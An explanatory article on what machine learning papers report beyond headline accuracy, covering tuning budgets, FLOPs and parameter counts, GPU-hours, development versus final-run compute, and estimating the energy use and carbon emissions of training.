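# Reporting beyond accuracy in machine learning papers: compute, energy, model size and fairness

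## What does a headline score leave out, and why did researchers ask for more?

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers in the field publish mainly at annual conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and they typically propose a method and support it with a single headline score, usually accuracy on a standard test. Since about 2019, some researchers have asked their colleagues to also report how much computation and electricity the work used, the resulting emissions, the size of the finished model, and how well it works for different groups of people.

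### Benchmarks and the state of the art

A benchmark is a fixed set of test examples and a rule for marking the answers. In ImageNet, a well-known benchmark, the model has to name the object in each photograph, and its score is the percentage it gets right. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their score on one benchmark. *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) defines a "state of the art" result as one whose accuracy on a benchmark exceeds that of every previously reported system. For years, people usually looked up such results on Papers with Code, a free website that collected papers, their software and their scores. Robert Stojnic of Papers with Code counted more than 120,000 papers and more than 2,500 leaderboards on the site, according to a summary of his presentation in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020).

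Shared benchmarks let unrelated teams compare methods quickly, and leaderboards limit how often a team can evaluate on the test data. *Show Your Work* (Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) credits these practices with sparing natural language processing some of the replication problems of psychology and medicine, but criticizes what happens before the test.

A model is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the formula on many examples, measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Researchers must choose some settings beforehand, called hyperparameters, such as the number of layers in a neural network or the size of each adjustment. They can't calculate the best values in advance, so they train the model repeatedly with different ones, score each version on examples set aside for this purpose (the validation set) and keep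 the best version. This is called tuning, and as Clemm and Wimalawarne point out in *Towards Green AI* (2024), it multiplies training time, cost and energy. The researchers then run the best version on the benchmark's test, and the paper reports that score. Inference is applying the finished model to new inputs. The final run is the training run that produced the published model. Development compute is all the computation the project used, including tuning, failed runs and abandoned ideas.

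Researchers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters. Google's BERT-large, a language model from 2018, has roughly 350 million. Clemm and Wimalawarne cite an estimate of 1.7 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023. Compute, the amount of calculation, is measured in FLOPs or GPU-hours. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers, and the FLOPs of a training run are the total number of these operations. Engineers also write FLOPS for operations per second, so Schwartz and colleagues avoid confusion by writing FPO for the total. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor, the chip that does most of this work, running for one hour, so eight of them running for five days use 960 GPU-hours.

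Electricity use is measured in kilowatt-hours, and one kilowatt-hour runs a 1,000-watt heater for an hour. Emissions are measured in CO2e, carbon dioxide equivalent, which expresses every greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide that would warm the climate as much. Multiplying electricity use by the local grid's carbon intensity, in grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, gives the emissions. Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*, report that their own experiments used 24.3 kilowatt-hours and emitted 8.0 kilograms of CO2e. They also quote typical carbon intensities of 820 grams for coal and 24 for hydroelectric power, so the same electricity would have produced about 20 kilograms with coal and 0.6 with hydroelectric power.

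### How far one score dominates

Several teams have measured how heavily papers rely on the headline metric. Their data end in 2022 or earlier, so the numbers are dated, but they show the habits that the reporting movement was reacting against.

In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) analysed the data on Papers with Code as of June 2020, which covered 32,209 results on 2,298 benchmark datasets from 3,867 papers published over twenty years. Accuracy was the most common metric, used for 38% of the datasets, followed by precision at 16%. The site listed only one metric for 77.2% of the datasets. Of the datasets that used accuracy, 83.1% had no other metric.

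This matters even to a reader who cares only about performance. If 95% of the test examples belong to one class, a program that always answers with that class scores 95% without having learned anything. Statisticians have proposed better measures for such imbalanced data, including the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes account of right and wrong answers on both classes. It appeared in none of the 2,298 datasets. Resource requirements such as parameter counts had only a minor place in the team's catalogue, under "other".

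Volunteers and software copied the scores onto the site, and a paper may contain figures that nobody copied. The 77.2% is therefore a better measure of what the field tracked publicly than of what authors reported.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) analyzed more than 3,500 sentences from the 100 most cited papers at NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and recorded every property presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization (performing well on new data or tasks) in 89% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Two papers acknowledged that their work could have bad effects, and one of them discussed those effects.

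Efficiency mostly fits the pattern too. Although 84% of the papers praised it, only 15% of those valued needing few resources. Authors mostly meant that a faster method let them train a bigger model or use more data for the same money. Birhane and colleagues chose influential papers rather than a random sample, and two readers of the same paper agreed only moderately on which values it contained, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the order of the list.

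Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger but shallower study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They ran word-list classifiers over 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Researchers in fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, while those in operating systems and computer architecture stressed efficiency along with performance. Birhane and colleagues had warned that keyword methods favour values that are easy to spot, and Jiang and colleagues covered only abstracts. Still, the two teams used very different methods and reached similar conclusions about what AI researchers advertise.

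### Green AI

In July 2019, Schwartz and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle published the proposal that gave the movement much of its vocabulary. They started from a chart by OpenAI researchers in which the compute used for leading models grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. An article in Communications of the ACM puts the doubling time at 3.4 months, compared with two years under Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for growth in computing speed. Schwartz and colleagues blamed the growth on the race for state-of-the-art scores. They coined "Red AI" for research that gains accuracy through massive computation, and "Green AI" for research that obtains new results without increasing computation, and preferably while reducing it.

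Their account of where the cost comes from fits in one line:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

Here R is a result, E is the computation that one example takes, D is how much training data there is, and H is how many hyperparameter settings the researchers try. The cost of R is proportional to E, D and H multiplied together, so doubling all three requires eight times as much computation.

All three were rising. For E, the computation per example, Google trained BERT-large on 64 of its specialised chips for four days, while Grover, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, needed 256 chips for two weeks at an estimated cost of $25,000. For D, the amount of training data, BERT-large learned from 3 billion word fragments and XLNet, which overtook it, from 32 billion. For H, the number of experiments, one Google team trained more than 12,800 networks while searching for a better design.

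H, the number of settings tried, is also the term that readers are least likely to see. Suppose two teams train the same kind of model on the same data and publish scores a point apart. If one team tried five settings and the other tried five hundred, the second result took a hundred times as much compute, but readers couldn't tell that from the test scores.

Schwartz and colleagues call the equation a simplification. It ignores how many times training passes through the data and assumes that every tuning run uses the same amount of compute. It also covers only the resources used to produce a result, not those used to serve the model to users afterwards. Henderson and colleagues regard serving as the larger part of resource use for systems in production.

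Adding compute was bringing smaller and smaller gains in accuracy. From ResNet to ResNeXt, two image-recognition models, the FLOPs needed to process one picture rose by almost 35%, while accuracy rose by 0.5%.

To show where researchers put their effort, Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers from the conferences ACL 2018 (language), NeurIPS 2018 (machine learning in general) and CVPR 2019 (computer vision). They classified each paper's claimed main contribution as better accuracy, better efficiency, both or something else. Accuracy was the target in 90% of papers at ACL, 80% at NeurIPS and 75% at CVPR. Only 10% at ACL and 20% at CVPR claimed a new efficiency result. The share at NeurIPS was 55%, but largely because theoretical papers there prove how fast an algorithm converges.

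The sample is tiny. If each conference supplied twenty papers, as the round percentages suggest, a single paper changes that conference's figure by five percentage points. The count is still compatible with the 84% that Birhane and colleagues found for efficiency, because authors often praise a method for being efficient but seldom set out to improve efficiency.

Schwartz and colleagues proposed that each paper report a "price tag", the cost of developing, training and running its model, alongside its accuracy. This would give later researchers a baseline to improve on. The team also wanted papers to plot accuracy against compute and against training set size, and reviewers to credit work that reduced a method's cost without improving its accuracy.

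"Green AI" proposes reporting total FLOPs, summed over all the tuning experiments, because the alternatives are harder to compare between models and laboratories. Carbon emissions depend on the local power supply. Electricity use and running time depend on the hardware, and running time also changes with whatever else the machine is doing. Two models with the same number of parameters can do very different amounts of work. FLOPs follow from the model's definition, so they are the same in every laboratory. The paper acknowledges that FLOPs don't account for memory and that an inefficient implementation can inflate the count. It describes Green AI as optional for researchers.

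Research on Green AI has grown since a 2019 paper of that name proposed the idea. In a review of 103 studies, also titled *Green AI*, Rojahn and Grum (2025) count 6 relevant articles from 2019 and 24 from 2024. They conclude that the field still lacks an AI-specific standard covering energy, carbon and water over a system's whole life.

### The separate reasons for reporting more

The price tag had to serve several purposes, and a figure that is right for one can be useless for another.

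Card and colleagues trained two models to sort film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment, a simple statistical method (logistic regression) and a neural network, and gave each 50 random hyperparameter settings. The network's best validation accuracy was 40.5%, against 39.8% for logistic regression. Under standard practice, a paper would report that the network won and stop there. But which method was better depended on the budget, and with fewer than ten settings to try, logistic regression was the better choice. Each of its training runs took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the network needed 39 seconds on a GPU.

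Researchers asked authors to publish a curve showing the expected best validation score from n trials, for every n up to the number actually run. Authors can calculate it from the scores they already have, without new experiments. If trials are random and independent, the chance that all n score v or less is the chance that one does, raised to the power n. This gives the probability that each score is the best of n, and the expected best is the average of the scores weighted by those probabilities. With four trials that scored 30, 35, 38 and 40, the expected best of one is their mean, 35.75, and the expected best of two is about 37.8.

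Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, objected that this estimator is biased, tending to underestimate, and derived an unbiased one. The original team replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021). They compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better, which they linked to lower variance and overall error. Tang and colleagues have the stronger argument if the reader wants the exact expected score, but the reply holds up for choosing between methods. Neither side disputed that a reader needs to know the tuning budget, in trials or in GPU-hours.

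Knowing the tuning budget is not enough to reproduce a result. Card and colleagues tried to match the published score of BiDAF, a common question-answering model, by random search. They needed 55 trials and about 18 days on a GPU before they could expect to reach it. The original paper gave no tuning budget, and they suspected that it had left out a mixture of experience and extensive tuning. A second team also needs the code, the hardware, the range of settings tried, the method for choosing among them, and the running time. None of the fifty conference papers from 2018 that Card and colleagues checked supplied everything on their list.

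Schwartz and colleagues wanted "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" to be able to write a paper that a leading conference would accept, and noted that nobody could reproduce the best BERT-large results on a single GPU. To judge whether it can afford a method, a poorly funded group needs to know the price in money, the GPU-hours and type of chip, and the parameter count, which largely determines how much memory the model needs. Total FLOPs help less, since a model with modest FLOPs may still not fit on the only machine available.

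Curves of score against computing budget also help such groups. In another experiment by Card and colleagues, an older way of representing words that needs less computation beat a newer one whenever the researcher had less than two hours of computing time.

Concern about emissions grew in 2019, when Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum published estimates of the carbon emitted by training language models. Later that year, Lottick, Susai and colleagues argued in *Energy Usage Reports* that reporting energy use is part of algorithmic accountability, the duty to answer for what one's software does. Their tool converts a program's electricity use into emissions and then into the equivalent miles driven by car.

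To show the climate impact of an experiment, a paper should report energy use in kilowatt-hours, emissions in CO2e and where the computers ran, for development as well as the final run. Schwartz and colleagues rejected carbon as a measure because it varies with location, which makes comparisons between methods unreliable. But for readers concerned about the climate, that variation is the most useful information in the report. Henderson and colleagues found that moving an experiment to a cleaner grid could cut its emissions by a factor of up to 30.

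An average score can hide a model's failures on a smaller group. The influential papers that Birhane and colleagues read measured performance as average correctness over individual predictions, each weighted equally. On a test of 900 people from one group and 100 from another, a model that is right for 98% of the larger group and 68% of the smaller scores 95% overall. The 2018 audit *Gender Shades* made such gaps in commercial face-analysis software widely known. Reporting compute or energy use would not reveal them. Disaggregated evaluation does so by giving separate results for each group, and fairness metrics measure the difference.

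### Whether disclosure reduces anything

Reporting emissions in an appendix does not by itself save electricity, because the researchers have already run the experiment and don't have to run the next one differently.

Birhane and colleagues suggest that even real gains in efficiency might not reduce resource use because of the Jevons paradox, in which people who can use a resource more efficiently often end up using more of it. Many of the papers they read offered evidence that efficiency allowed larger models and datasets, but none offered evidence that it reduced hardware, data collection or emissions.

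Supporters of reporting argue that people cannot manage what they have not measured. Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020), in *Carbontracker*, hope that practitioners who know their footprint will take steps to reduce it. Henderson and colleagues add that publishing figures creates social pressure, rewards efficient models, and lets people weigh a model's benefits against its costs. As evidence that reporting changes behaviour, they cite research on product labels and awareness campaigns, which they acknowledge work only in some contexts. Consumers choosing between products are also only loosely comparable to laboratories trying to set records.

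In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) recommend that papers state emissions "to foster competition on more than just model quality". They calculate that four good practices can cut the energy used in training by a factor of up to 100 and its emissions by a factor of up to 1,000. The calculation shows how large the savings could be, but not whether publishing emissions would lead anyone to make them. They also report that machine learning stayed below 15% of Google's energy use for three years, but a steady share of a growing total means that machine learning's energy use still grew.

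Doubt about whether reporting changes researchers' habits weakens some reasons for reporting more than others. Even if no author changes a habit, a reader who learns that one method had a hundred times the tuning budget of its rival can discount the claim, and a hospital that sees a model fail on a group of its patients can decline to buy it. The environmental case, however, depends on changed habits. If the Jevons paradox holds, it also depends on publishing total energy use, because the energy used per example can fall every year while a laboratory's total rises.

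## What do reported figures for compute and model size mean?

A paper that reports compute or model size usually gives one or more of four figures: parameters, FLOPs, GPU-hours and latency, which is the time the model takes to respond. Authors can work out the first two from the model's design, but they have to measure the other two on a particular machine. A small model can be slow and a very large one can take little compute to run, so the four figures are not interchangeable, although readers often treat them as if they were.

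### Parameters, active parameters and file size

The parameter count is the easiest figure to obtain, because software can add up the entries in the model's tables. It mainly tells a reader how much memory the model needs, and even for that the reader must also know the precision, meaning the number of bits that store each parameter:

File size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose parameters anyone can download, gives a total of 116.83 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, a common format, they would fill 234 gigabytes. OpenAI instead stores 114.71 billion of them at 4.25 bits each, which takes 61 gigabytes. If the rest use 16 bits, the whole file comes to 65 gigabytes, or 60.7 gibibytes (units of 2³⁰ bytes), close to the 60.8 listed in the card. The model therefore fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, as OpenAI notes on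 its *gpt-oss-120b* download page, but it would need three at 16 bits per parameter.

The model is also a mixture of experts. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter helps process every token (a word or a piece of one). In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers hold many blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, since the machine has to keep every expert in memory. The number of active parameters, those that process a given token, largely determines the amount of arithmetic. Only 5.13 billion of gpt-oss-120b's parameters are active, about 4% of the total.

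The number of active parameters predicts electricity use quite well. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) report on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. The dense model with 1 billion parameters used 10 megawatt-hours of electricity per trillion training tokens, while the mixture-of-experts model, with 7 billion parameters in total and 1 billion active, used 10.8. They attribute the small difference mostly to routing.

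Developers don't all count active parameters the same way, however. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31.75 billion parameters. Each of its 23 expert layers has 128 experts, of which the router picks six for each token, plus one that every token uses. The active count is 3.31 billion without the input embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers) and 3.75 billion with them. Looking up a row in a table takes almost no arithmetic, so there is a good case for leaving the embeddings out, as OpenAI does.

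Counting the input and output tables as active parameters matters much more for small models. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) compares a dense model and a mixture of experts with 1.01 billion parameters each. It reports 302 million active parameters for the mixture of experts, of which the input and output tables account for 197 million by the paper's formula. The paper therefore warns that its active counts do not put dense and mixture-of-experts models on an equal footing in FLOPs.

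### Counting operations

To process a token, a language model mostly multiplies each active parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, which gives the usual rule of thumb for inference:

FLOPs ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The tokens include the prompt and the answer. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (McGinness, Pagendam and Offner, 2026) recommends the rule to researchers who use language models, and cites experiments in which the rule's estimate was within 10% of the actual count.

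Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) uses the standard approximation that the backward pass costs twice as much as the forward one. Training on a token therefore takes three times as many operations as merely processing it, and the rule becomes:

FLOPs ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For a 1,000-token conversation with gpt-oss-120b, the rule gives 2 × 5.13 billion × 1,000, or about 10 trillion FLOPs. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 234 trillion. For training, the Allen Institute used 4 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 7B, a dense model with 7 billion parameters. The result is 6 × 7 billion × 4 trillion, or 1.7 × 10²³ FLOPs.

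*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses the rule-of-thumb training formula for all its models because it ignores differences in implementation. The formula also ignores some real differences in compute, such as those caused by the length of the text. Language models use a step called attention, in which each token draws on the other tokens in the text, so the work per token grows with the number of tokens. In the formula that *LLaDA MoE v2* uses, a plain attention layer of width 2,048 needs 34 million FLOPs per token for the part that the rule of thumb covers. Comparing the token with the rest of the text adds 17 million FLOPs if the text has 2,048 tokens, and 268 million if it has 32,768. The rule of thumb can therefore give far too low an estimate for long documents.

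The factor of 6 also fails when researchers adapt an existing model by training only a few of its parameters and freezing the rest. Frozen parameters are still used in the forward pass but need less computation in the backward pass. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates training compute from the information that developers publish with their models, adjusts the parameter count to account for this.

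A bigger source of confusion is which parts of training the compute figure covers. Developers now train a language model in several stages, starting with pretraining on a huge body of general text, followed by post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. *Limite 1B* (2026) charts models by training compute and describes the figures in its appendix as "an estimate, not a measured total". The figure for the paper's own model leaves out reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model practises on problems and training reinforces whatever scored well. The figure for one rival covers only a stage of training on code, and the figure for another covers only the last trillion tokens before post-training. Two points on such a chart can therefore differ because they cover different parts of training.

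Even the unit of an operation count is ambiguous. The survey *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a disagreement over whether a multiplication and the addition that follows it are one operation or two. Some authors avoid the problem by reporting multiply-accumulates (MACs), which count the pair once. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) uses two sentences to state that it counts MACs and to list the small operations it leaves out, such as normalization and the selection of experts, so a reader can redo the count.

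Finally, the rule requires the active parameter count, which companies with proprietary models rarely publish (a later section covers what they disclose). McGinness and colleagues suggest assuming 50 billion for the leading models, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model they consider about as good, has roughly that many. They intend this figure only for order-of-magnitude estimates. Models with similar scores can differ greatly in size, so the figure can't be used to compare two companies' products.

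### GPU-hours and speed

GPU-hours come from a project's logs. Since cloud companies rent GPUs by the hour, the figure translates easily into money. It says less about the amount of calculation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Engineers call the fraction of a chip's top speed that a program achieves its utilization, and it links the two measures:

GPU-hours = FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOPs per second × utilization × 3,600)

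In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that a chip runs at 15% to 35% of its peak of 989 trillion operations per second during pretraining. At those rates, the 1.7 × 10²³ FLOPs of OLMo 2 7B would take about 135,000 to 315,000 GPU-hours.

According to *EngGPT2* (2026), pretraining took about 235,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chip at a measured average of 21% of its peak speed, which comes to 5.5 × 10²² FLOPs. Utilization was 14% when training on longer texts and 8% in one other stage. A reader who saw only the GPU-hours and assumed that the chips ran at full speed would overestimate the FLOPs almost fivefold.

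Hours on different chips are not comparable either. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) studied the development of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models, which used both Nvidia H100 and AMD chips. Each AMD chip contains two processors, which the paper counts as separate GPUs. Each processor drew about 200 watts, compared with about 600 for an H100, and the paper reports the H100 and AMD hours separately. It also found that during reinforcement learning, the GPUs that update the model were idle about 75% of the time while other GPUs generated the model's practice answers, and those idle hours count in full.

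Latency and throughput measure speed. Latency is the time for one pass through the model, and throughput is the number of examples it processes per second. A system that takes one second to process 100 pictures together has a throughput of 100 pictures per second, but each user still waits a second. Speed is the measure that matters most directly to users, but it is the least likely to carry over to a different setup, because it depends on the chip, the number of examples processed together, the software and the programmer's skill. *The Framework Tax* (2023) reports that counts of operations often fail to predict speed.

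### When the measures disagree

In *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021), Dehghani, Arnab and three colleagues, all at Google Research, set out to show that researchers can make almost any design look efficient by choosing the right measure. Their simplest case is the Vision Transformer, an image model that cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. They measured the speed of the same design with four patch sizes on Google's own chips.

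| Patch size (pixels) | Tokens per picture | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs per picture (billions) | Milliseconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 785 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16 × 16 | 197 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| 32 × 32 | 50 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| 64 × 64 | 17 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

In the table, the version with the fewest parameters needs 84 times as many FLOPs as the one with the most, and takes 65 times as long. Its smaller patches produce more tokens, and the model applies the same parameters to every token. For the 16 × 16 version, the rule of thumb gives 2 × 86.6 million parameters × 197 tokens, or 34 billion FLOPs. This is about twice the published 17.63 billion, evidently because the published figure counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation.

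Shared parameters cause a similar reversal. A Universal Transformer passes its input through the same layer repeatedly, where a standard Transformer has a new layer each time. A model that used one layer 24 times would store a twenty-fourth of the layer parameters of a standard 24-layer model but do the same amount of computation. Dehghani and colleagues compared Universal Transformers with standard ones and with Switch Transformers, an early mixture-of-experts design. The Universal Transformer was close to the best in quality for a given number of parameters and the Switch Transformer did badly, but the order reversed when they judged by FLOPs or speed. Sharing also saves less memory during training than the parameter count suggests, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results of every pass for the backward calculation.

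Parallelism is another reason that FLOPs and speed can differ. A GPU can do thousands of multiplications within a layer at once, but it has to finish one layer before it starts the next. Dehghani and colleagues compared a 48-layer Vision Transformer with a shallower one that had wider layers. The two had roughly the same parameters and FLOPs, and by those measures the deep model was clearly more efficient. Measured in milliseconds per image, the wide model was no worse, because it could do more of its work in parallel.

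Memory access is another reason FLOPs can be a poor guide to speed. On current chips, fetching a number from memory can take much longer than multiplying it, and FLOPs count only the multiplication. Researchers can set most of a model's parameters to zero and skip them, but in practice speed improves far less than the number of operations falls, because the chip handles scattered numbers inefficiently. Splitting one large table of parameters into several small ones can remove 75% of the FLOPs and still make the model slower on a GPU, whose software is built for large blocks.

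Hardware can also increase resource use in ways that no formula would predict. The Google chips in these experiments padded every input to a multiple of 128 tokens, so an input of 257 tokens took up the space of 384. Adding one token to a 256-token input, which needed no padding, could therefore raise memory use by half.

The choice of measure affects which models come out best in published comparisons. On ImageNet, the EfficientNet models gave the best accuracy for a given number of parameters or FLOPs, while the Swin Transformers gave the best accuracy for a given speed. EfficientNet's advantage on FLOPs is to be expected, since its designers had searched for architectures with low FLOPs.

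Matching two models on one measure to make a comparison fair can handicap one of them on another. Matching parameter counts puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage, because most of their parameters are idle at any moment. Matching FLOPs can also be unfair. Dehghani and colleagues criticize a paper that compared a new design with 425 million parameters and 40 layers to a BERT shrunk to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, so that both did the same amount of computation. The small BERT would have been much faster, but it was too small to compete on quality.

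Dehghani and colleagues recommend that papers report every available measure, plot quality against each one, and limit efficiency claims to the set-up tested. They concede that the measures usually move together within one family of models, so one measure is often enough for a paper that only scales up its own design. Their timings come from chips that are now several generations old, but the reasons the measures disagree still hold. The problem has grown for parameter counts, since a mixture-of-experts model like gpt-oss-120b has 23 times as many parameters as it uses on any one token.

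### How the tuning budget changes the winner

All these figures describe a single model, whereas a headline score is usually the best of many. The expected best score after n tuning trials, which Dodge and colleagues proposed in *Show Your Work*, makes the number of attempts visible. Written out, the formula is:

Expected best of n = sum over all scores v of v × [P(score ≤ v)ⁿ − P(score < v)ⁿ]

The bracket is the probability that v is the highest of n independent random trials.

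Suppose method A scores 80, 81, 82 or 83 depending on its settings, and method B scores 60, 70, 80 or 90, with each outcome equally likely. Two trials of either method give sixteen equally likely pairs of scores. The method's lowest score is the best of the pair in one of the sixteen, its second lowest in three, its third lowest in five and its highest in seven. The expected best score for A is therefore (1 × 80 + 3 × 81 + 5 × 82 + 7 × 83) ÷ 16, or 82.1. The same weights give 81.3 for B.

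| Tuning trials | Expected best, method A | Expected best, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.5 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 82.1 | 81.3 |
| 3 | 82.4 | 84.4 |
| 4 | 82.6 | 86.2 |

A is the better choice for someone who can run only one or two trials, and B for anyone who can run at least three. A paper that tried every setting and reported only the best scores would show B ahead by 90 to 83, which is true but doesn't help a group that can't run three trials.

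The table treats the four scores as the only possible outcomes. In a real project, they would come from a sample of a much larger number of possible settings, so the bias that Tang and colleagues found would matter. The unbiased alternative averages the best score over every set of distinct trials. For sets of two, it gives 82.3 for A and 83.3 for B, so B would already be ahead. With only four trials per method, the reader can be confident that the ranking changes with the budget, but not of the exact budget at which it changes.

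Dodge and colleagues found such reversals in published research. An earlier paper had advised researchers to freeze ELMo, a pretrained language component, rather than continue training it on the new task. Dodge and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a budget of about six hours to one day, but continued training did better with ten days. They also re-tuned four models from the paper that introduced SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The simplest model needed 2 trials to match its published score, and the paper's own new model needed 20. With a large budget, all four did much better than published, and which model did best depended on the budget. Dodge and colleagues had to guess the range of settings to search because the original paper didn't give it.

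If a method with a small tuning budget beats one with a large budget, a reader can trust the result, because more tuning would only widen the gap. If the method with the large budget wins, the cause could be the method or the tuning. Caution is also needed with claims that a new method is nearly as good as an old one with a fraction of the training compute. Dehghani and colleagues point out that nobody may have tried to train the old method with less compute. In one of their examples, an image model on a short training schedule improved quickly and then stalled, while on a longer schedule it improved slowly and ended up more accurate.

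The curve can't show what would happen beyond the number of trials that the authors ran, and it assumes that they chose settings at random, whereas many researchers adjust them by hand. Giving two methods the same number of trials doesn't necessarily mean tuning them with equal effort, because researchers already know which settings are likely to work for a familiar method.

### What the final run leaves out

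Tuning is only one part of development compute, and until recently there were hardly any public figures for the total. Four studies now give some idea of it, but their figures differ widely.

In their 2025 paper, Morrison and colleagues counted 813 development runs for the earlier OLMo models. These runs used 680,000 of the project's 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41%. Development produced about half the emissions of the final training, or a third of the combined total.

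For their successors, the Olmo 3 models, Morrison and colleagues' 2026 paper reports 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which development took 6.85 million, or 82%. Someone who knew only the figure for the final runs would have underestimated the total by a factor of more than five. The total also leaves out 4.9 million hours that the AMD processors spent generating artificial training data. The paper compares its 82% with "roughly 50%" of total compute for the earlier models, but the 2025 paper gave that 50% relative to final training. As a share of total GPU-hours, development rose from 41% to 82%.

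Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining, which has a very large final run, and more than 91% for each stage of post-training. Reasoning models also need much more compute for the final post-training runs. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these runs took 96,561 GPU-hours for the reasoning version and 7,128 for the instruction-following version.

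The most lopsided case is Moshi, a model for spoken conversation by the Paris laboratory Kyutai. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026), which draws on Kyutai's internal logs, reports that the final runs used less than 4% of about 3 million GPU-hours. Design and tuning took 71%, and debugging and failed runs almost 14%. Another 11% went on safety analyses and ablation studies, in which researchers retrain a model with one component removed or changed to see what it contributes. The ablation studies were mostly run after the final model was finished, and reviewers generally expect them, so the publication process accounts for some of the compute.

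López-Rauhut and colleagues think that novelty explains much of the gap. For Moshi's conventional language model component, the final run used 15.5% of the compute. Kyutai was also a new laboratory, so its logs include early exploration that an established laboratory would have done during previous projects. For BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, the final run used 31% of the compute, but that count covered only the work on one computer cluster. The final run's share depends on which work is counted, and there is no standard for deciding what to include.

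Denain and Wu divided the estimated cost of each company's final runs by its total spending on compute for research and development, and got 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax. The spending includes basic research and models that the companies never released, so these shares are not strictly comparable with those for a single project. Denain and Wu warn that experiments usually run at lower utilization than final runs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. The final runs' share would therefore be larger if measured in FLOPs. Morrison and colleagues cite this work in support of their own figure but conclude that using FLOPs would widen the gap between final runs and total compute, which seems to be a mistake.

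The cost of the final run is still worth publishing because it approximates what another group would pay to train the same model from a finished recipe, but it is a poor guide to what the research cost. The total research cost was 1.7 times that of the final runs for the earlier OLMo models, 5.6 times for Olmo 3 and more than 25 times for Moshi, so outsiders can't apply a standard multiplier. Morrison and colleagues ask developers to publish at least their own multiplier, which any laboratory that logs its GPU use could calculate.

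## How are the energy use and carbon emissions of an experiment measured?

A project's GPU-hours become an estimate of its emissions after three multiplications:

Energy in kWh = number of GPUs × hours × average power in watts ÷ 1,000

Facility energy = energy × PUE

Emissions in kg CO2e = facility energy × carbon intensity in g/kWh ÷ 1,000

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity its computers use. Most of the remaining electricity goes to cooling and voltage conversion losses. Patterson and colleagues give an industry average of 1.58 for 2020 and about 1.10 for the large cloud companies.

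Suppose a team trains a model on eight GPUs for 72 hours, and each GPU, with its share of the rest of the server, draws 400 watts on average. The server uses 230 kWh, and at a PUE of 1.2 the data centre uses 276 kWh. At 36 grams of CO2e per kWh, roughly Sweden's average, the run emits about 10 kg. At 143 grams, roughly Denmark's, it emits about 40 kg. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (Wilson, Millard and colleagues, 2026) uses a world average of 445 grams, which gives 123 kg. Its lowest and highest national figures are 21 grams for Lesotho and 1,310 for Turkmenistan, which give 6 kg and 362 kg.

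Carbon intensity also changes from day to day. *How to Estimate Carbon Footprint When Training Deep Learning Models* (Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue, 2023) lists daily averages for France of 64 grams on 5 March 2023 and 137 grams on 29 March. The example run would have emitted 18 kg at the first rate and 38 kg at the second. Most estimates use yearly averages, which don't show these changes.

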